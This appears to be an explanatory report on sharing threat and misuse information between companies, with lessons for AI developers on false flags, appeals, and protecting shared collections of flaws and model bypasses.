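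A channel between the US and Chinese governments could be most useful if AI agents from one country broke into important systems in the other, because the government under attack would need to hear quickly that nobody had ordered it. The channel is less suitable for reporting an ordinary bypass of a model's safeguards or a suspicious account, because a warning from OpenAI to DeepSeek would have to pass through officials in Washington and Beijing, and either government could withhold it.

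## Does sharing work, and whom can it hurt?

No exchange between AI developers has published results that outsiders can check. The best evidence comes from older exchanges of network addresses, file hashes and suspicious accounts. Researchers and government auditors who examined these exchanges found that the data was often incomplete and sometimes wrong. A wrong entry can block a harmless website or shut a harmless person out of several companies' services, so the value of an exchange depends on how its members handle mistakes.

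### How much do threat feeds catch?

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and eight feeds of malicious file hashes. Some were free public lists, and others came from paid services or from Facebook's ThreatExchange, where hundreds of companies and organisations share threat data. The researchers collected them hourly from December 2017 to July 2018.

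To measure what the feeds missed, the researchers compared them with a separate record from a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Few people have a reason to contact an unused address, so a computer that tries many of them is probably scanning the internet for targets. In three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanners, and all the scanning feeds together listed less than 2% of them. Even among scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10%.

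The addresses that the feeds listed were mostly plausible, since 85% of them also appeared in the telescope's records. But 21 of the 47 feeds included addresses of popular websites, such as GitHub and Dropbox. A company that automatically blocked everything on those lists would have cut its staff off from services they use every day. Larger feeds were not consistently more accurate or faster than small ones.

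The feeds also overlapped little. In the scanning category, 73% of addresses appeared in only one feed, as did 88% in the password-guessing category and over 97% in each of the other four. Li and colleagues found much the same pattern in data from another year, 2016.

Paying more does not seem to solve the problem. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) studied two leading commercial providers of a kind that charges roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. One researcher interned at a customer of both, which gave the team data that the providers' licences normally keep from outsiders. Both providers claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups, but their lists for these groups overlapped on average by only 2.5% for file hashes, 2.8% for network addresses and 4% for domain names.

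Such a small overlap is worrying because it suggests that the providers together miss most of a group's domains. Suppose that two providers each list 100 domains used by one group, and that four domains are on both lists. The second provider has found 4% of the domains that the first one found. If it has also found about 4% of all the group's domains, the group has about 2,500, and the two providers together know 196 of them, or about 8%. The estimate of 2,500 is too high if the providers look in different places, because their lists will then overlap less than chance would predict. The providers may also disagree about which attacks belong to the group.

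When an indicator appeared on both lists, one provider listed it on average more than a month after the other. That average comes from a few dozen indicators, so it is much less certain than the overlap figure.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence. Most worried less about missed attacks than about wasting analysts' time, and preferred short, carefully selected lists. One interviewee, from an oil and gas company, said of a network of companies in the same industry that "we quite often get the information earlier there" than from paid providers. This is one person's impression, but it supports direct exchange between companies with similar problems.

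A later study of a volunteer community suggests the same. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition collected suspected malicious domains during the pandemic. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat found that existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the domains on the coalition's blocklist when it listed them. For domains connected with COVID-19, the figure was only 25.1%. A group that focuses on one subject may therefore add more new information than one that collects everything. However, some of the domains that other systems hadn't flagged could have been harmless.

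These studies measure the data, not the attacks it prevents. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reported that research on how well shared threat data works against attacks was still limited. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with and without the data, and companies rarely agree to go without warnings for an experiment.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

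Since 2016, the US government has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free CISA service through which companies and agencies send one another indicators in machine-readable form. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), which oversees CISA, has audited it every two years.

DHS OIG (2020) recommended better information, system upgrades and more staff, but DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reported that the same problems remained. The auditors spoke to eight participants, who said that most indicators came with too little context to act on. A company might receive an address without learning how it had been used or whether it was still dangerous. Some indicators were well known to be harmless, and CISA responded by improving the list of entries that AIS should never distribute.

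CISA also claimed that the number of indicators had risen by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020. The auditors could not confirm this. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and had to ask a contractor to count.

The number then fell by 93% in two years, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* reported that the number of participants dropped from 304 to 135 over the same period. The volume recovered in 2024, but the number of participants did not.

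| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

According to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a single cybersecurity platform that joined CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) program in March 2024 supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. If that platform left, the volume would fall sharply again. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. CISA expected to finish weighing the program's costs and benefits by the end of June 2026 but does not appear to have announced a decision.

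Other evidence is more favourable. In the latest review, the participants whom the auditors interviewed called AIS useful and effective. But only 10 of the 135 they approached gave feedback, and satisfied users may be more likely to reply. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews of seven departments and agencies, concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024 and found no known harm to Americans' privacy or civil liberties. That is somewhat reassuring, although a person whom a company blocks because of a shared indicator might never find out why.

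### What carries over to AI developers

Each AI developer probably also sees parts of the threat that the others don't. The experience with AIS suggests that volume is a poor measure of their exchange. If members of the Frontier Model Forum exchanged ten times as many reports as the year before, the increase might come entirely from one member uploading a large collection of jailbreaks. A better measure would be the number of reports that led another member to find an attacker or repair a safeguard.

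The Forum has some advantages over AIS. It covers narrow subjects, and analysts at its six members can ask each other for missing context. AIS sends data to organisations as different as banks and federal agencies, many of which have nobody to investigate an unexplained address.

The overlap figures for addresses don't apply to bypasses. Bypasses are much harder to match, so counting exact matches would understate their overlap.

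AI developers also lack anything like the telescope, so they can't tell how much misuse none of them notices. As a partial substitute, they could hire testers to run harmless imitations of known campaigns on several companies' services. Suppose the testers run 50 campaigns, each across three companies, and 20 are noticed by at least one company. If its warning leads both other companies to the testers' accounts in 12 of those 20 cases, the exchange's detection rate is 40% and its successful warning rate is 60%. Real attackers may hide better than the testers, but the companies could repeat the exercise each year to see whether the rates improve.

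### Exchanges about people and what they post

Social media companies have more experience with sharing information about users. In November 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry group that combats online child sexual abuse, launched Lantern. When a participating company finds an offender, it can upload signals such as an email address, a username or the hash of an abusive image. Other participants can then search their own services for the same signals. Offenders often meet children on one service and persuade them to move to another, so each company may see only part of the abuse.

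In Lantern's pilot phase, the file storage company Mega shared web addresses linked to abuse. Meta used them to investigate its own services and removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. According to the Tech Coalition's transparency report for 2024, Lantern participants uploaded almost 300,000 new signals that year, bringing the total to just over a million, and took action against more than 100,000 accounts.

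These figures are stronger evidence than a count of signals, because they show that recipients acted. But they don't show how many offenders the companies would have caught anyway, or how many of the accounts belonged to innocent people. Dividing 100,000 by a million doesn't give a success rate, since one signal can lead to many accounts or to none.

The Tech Coalition commissioned an assessment of the programme's effects on human rights. It also says that a signal is a clue, not proof, and that each company has to investigate before it acts under its own rules. AI developers could adopt the same rule, but their evidence is often weaker. An image of child abuse is illegal almost regardless of who has it, while a request for code that tests passwords can be legitimate.

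The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) also has this problem of context. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 and share hashes of terrorist images and videos through its database. These hashes stay similar when somebody crops or compresses a picture, unlike the kind that changes completely when a single character changes. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook contributed hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions of the video. Each company could then find copies without waiting for users to report them.

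Civil liberties groups object that outsiders can't inspect the material behind the hashes. If a company wrongly labels a video as terrorism, the error can lead to removals on many services, and the person who posted the video won't know which company made the error. A recruiter and a human rights investigator may post the same recording for opposite reasons. Groups that archive evidence of war crimes in Syria have lost material when platforms deleted videos as extremist. The legal scholar evelyn douek has called arrangements like this "content cartels", because a few large companies can end up setting the rules for everyone.

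GIFCT replies that the database contains hashes and no information about who posted the material, and that each member decides how to handle a match. It has since become an independent organisation, published transparency reports, commissioned a human rights assessment and given members a way to dispute a hash. These changes answer part of the criticism, but a small company without reviewers may still delete every match automatically. Leaving the decision to members protects users only if someone reviews the matched material.

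### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose Developer A has a million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,090 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are right, or about 8%. Harmless accounts outnumber malicious ones by so much that even a tiny error rate produces most of the flags. If 1,000 of the million accounts were malicious, the same detector would flag 900 of them and about 1,000 harmless ones, so 47% of its flags would be right. The share of flags that are right depends on how common misuse is, and AI developers don't publish that figure.

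Now suppose everybody also uses Developers B and C, and both copy A's flags and ban the accounts. The 90 malicious users lose all three services, but so do 1,000 harmless people. The share of correct bans remains 8%. But three companies have now banned each person, and anybody who compares the companies' records could mistake this for three separate findings, which is a form of circular reporting.

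Three detectors can do much better if their errors are independent. If all three are as good as A's and the companies ban only people whom at least two of them flag, they catch about 97 of the 100 malicious users. The chance that a given pair of detectors both wrongly flag a harmless person is 0.001², or one in a million. There are three pairs, so the companies would wrongly ban about three people.

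In practice, the same people may look suspicious to every detector. Suppose 100 of A's 1,000 false flags are on security researchers whom all three detectors flag. The companies would then wrongly ban about 102 people along with the 97 malicious ones, so only about half the bans would be right. If B and C copy A's flags into their own records, all 1,090 people A flagged will have three flags, and the two-flag rule will filter out none of A's false flags.

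### What helps the people who are wrongly flagged?

Human review removes most errors, but it matters who reviews. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the malicious accounts and correctly clears 95% of the harmless ones. If A reviews its flags before sharing them and the others copy its decisions, 81 malicious users and 50 harmless ones lose all three services. About 62% of the bans are now correct.

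If three companies review the flags separately and their mistakes are independent, a harmless person loses access to all three only if every company makes a mistake. With a 5% error rate at each company, the chance of that is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

| Procedure | Malicious users banned by all three | Harmless users banned by all three | Harmless users banned by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C copy A's flags | 90 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
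| B and C copy A's reviewed decisions | 81 | 50 | 50 |
| Each company reviews the flags itself | 66 | fewer than 1 | 143 |

Separate review leaves the total number of wrong bans at 150, as the last two rows show, but spreads them over more people, most of whom keep access to two services. That is probably better for somebody who needs an AI model for work, but it also lets more malicious users keep an account somewhere. At 20 minutes per flag, three separate reviews take 1,090 hours, compared with about 363 for one company's review.

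Reviewers need the right evidence as well as enough time. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin at a nurse's request. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and Google disabled his account and reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account, according to a 2022 New York Times investigation. Another company that reviewed only the photographs could easily have made the same mistake. An AI developer that shares a user's name should therefore also tell the others what the user did and what innocent explanation it considered, within the limits of privacy law.

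Expiry dates stop old mistakes from piling up. If A wrongly flags 1,000 different people every month and B never deletes a flag, B has 12,000 harmless people on its list after a year. If flags expire after 90 days, it has about 3,000. A can renew a flag when it has new evidence, so an active attacker can stay on the list. But a harmless person can still be on the list for 90 days, which is a long time if they need the service immediately.

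Correction notices and appeals work best together. Suppose that B and C have copied A's flags and banned the 1,000 harmless people. If 30% of them appeal to A and 80% of those appeals succeed, A restores 240 accounts. Correction notices from A would let B and C restore the same people's accounts, another 480 in total. Without the notices, each person would have to win two more appeals. For this to work, A has to record who received each flag, and B and C must have agreed to reopen a case when A withdraws its accusation. The other 760 people are still banned, so appeals can't make up for a careless first decision.

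A person can appeal effectively only if they know what went wrong. B could tell a banned user that it relied partly on another company's information, and forward the appeal to that company without naming it. During a live investigation, B might need to delay this explanation to avoid warning a real attacker. An exchange should limit the delay, or companies could postpone the explanation indefinitely.

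Security testers, biologists and researchers who study extremist propaganda are much more likely than most people to be wrongly suspected, because their requests can look dangerous. A developer could let them register their work in advance and ask an employer or university to confirm it. With the person's consent, companies could share that confirmation as readily as they share suspicions. However, attackers would also try to obtain it, and researchers without an employer would have more trouble getting it.

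### When the exchange itself leaks

A central store of unpatched flaws or working bypasses would attract attackers. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that an intruder had broken into the private part of its flaw-tracking system. A privileged user had reused a password that leaked from another website. The intruder read about 185 confidential reports, including 53 about severe flaws.

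Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the severe flaws by the time the intruder saw them, which left ten that could still be used against up-to-date browsers. Mozilla took more than four months to fix three of these, including one that took almost a year. Attackers used at least one of the flaws the intruder had seen against Firefox users. Mozilla then required a second login step for privileged users, reduced their number and limited what each could see.

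A clearinghouse could lose many more than ten flaws in a theft. The average number of unpatched flaws it holds equals the number that arrive each week multiplied by the average number of weeks until repair. If 200 arrive each week and a repair takes six weeks, a thief who copies the collection gets about 1,200 usable flaws. Reducing the repair time to three weeks would halve that number, so faster patching also limits the damage from a theft.

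A software flaw can remain dangerous after a patch is available. In April 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools it had taken from the US National Security Agency. A month earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the most important flaw the tools exploited, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry malware used that flaw to disrupt companies and hospitals around the world.

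Shared information can leak through members as well as intruders. Microsoft gives selected security companies early details of its patches so that they can prepare their products. In 2012 it expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech from this programme for breaking its confidentiality agreement, after attack code for a Windows flaw had appeared online. The expulsion may have deterred later leaks, but the code was already public.

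The most effective safeguard is to collect less in one place. The clearinghouse could hold only the case number, affected product, severity and a contact, while the finder keeps the working attack and sends it directly to whoever has to write the patch. The clearinghouse's records would still need protection, because they would show a thief which products to examine, and the thief could use an AI model to search those products for flaws. But the records would be less useful to a thief than finished attacks.

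Dividing the store also limits the damage. If the 1,200 flaws sit in ten equal compartments with separate logins, one stolen password exposes 120 of them. Staff who only remove duplicates don't need to see working attacks, and the system can stop anyone from downloading more than a few cases a day without a colleague's approval.

Bypass collections are harder to keep small, because developers reuse old bypasses to test new models. Members could store the descriptions together but keep the working prompts only where somebody needs them for a test. They could also add a few fake bypasses that ask about a made-up product. If that product's name turns up in a stranger's prompts, the collection has probably leaked, and the developers can start looking for its other prompts.

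A leaked list of suspects needs a different response, because a patch can't repair a person's reputation. In the example above, anyone who stole and published A's 1,090 flags would be accusing about 1,000 harmless people of misuse. An exchange can reduce this danger by matching accounts privately and deleting flags when they expire, including members' copies.
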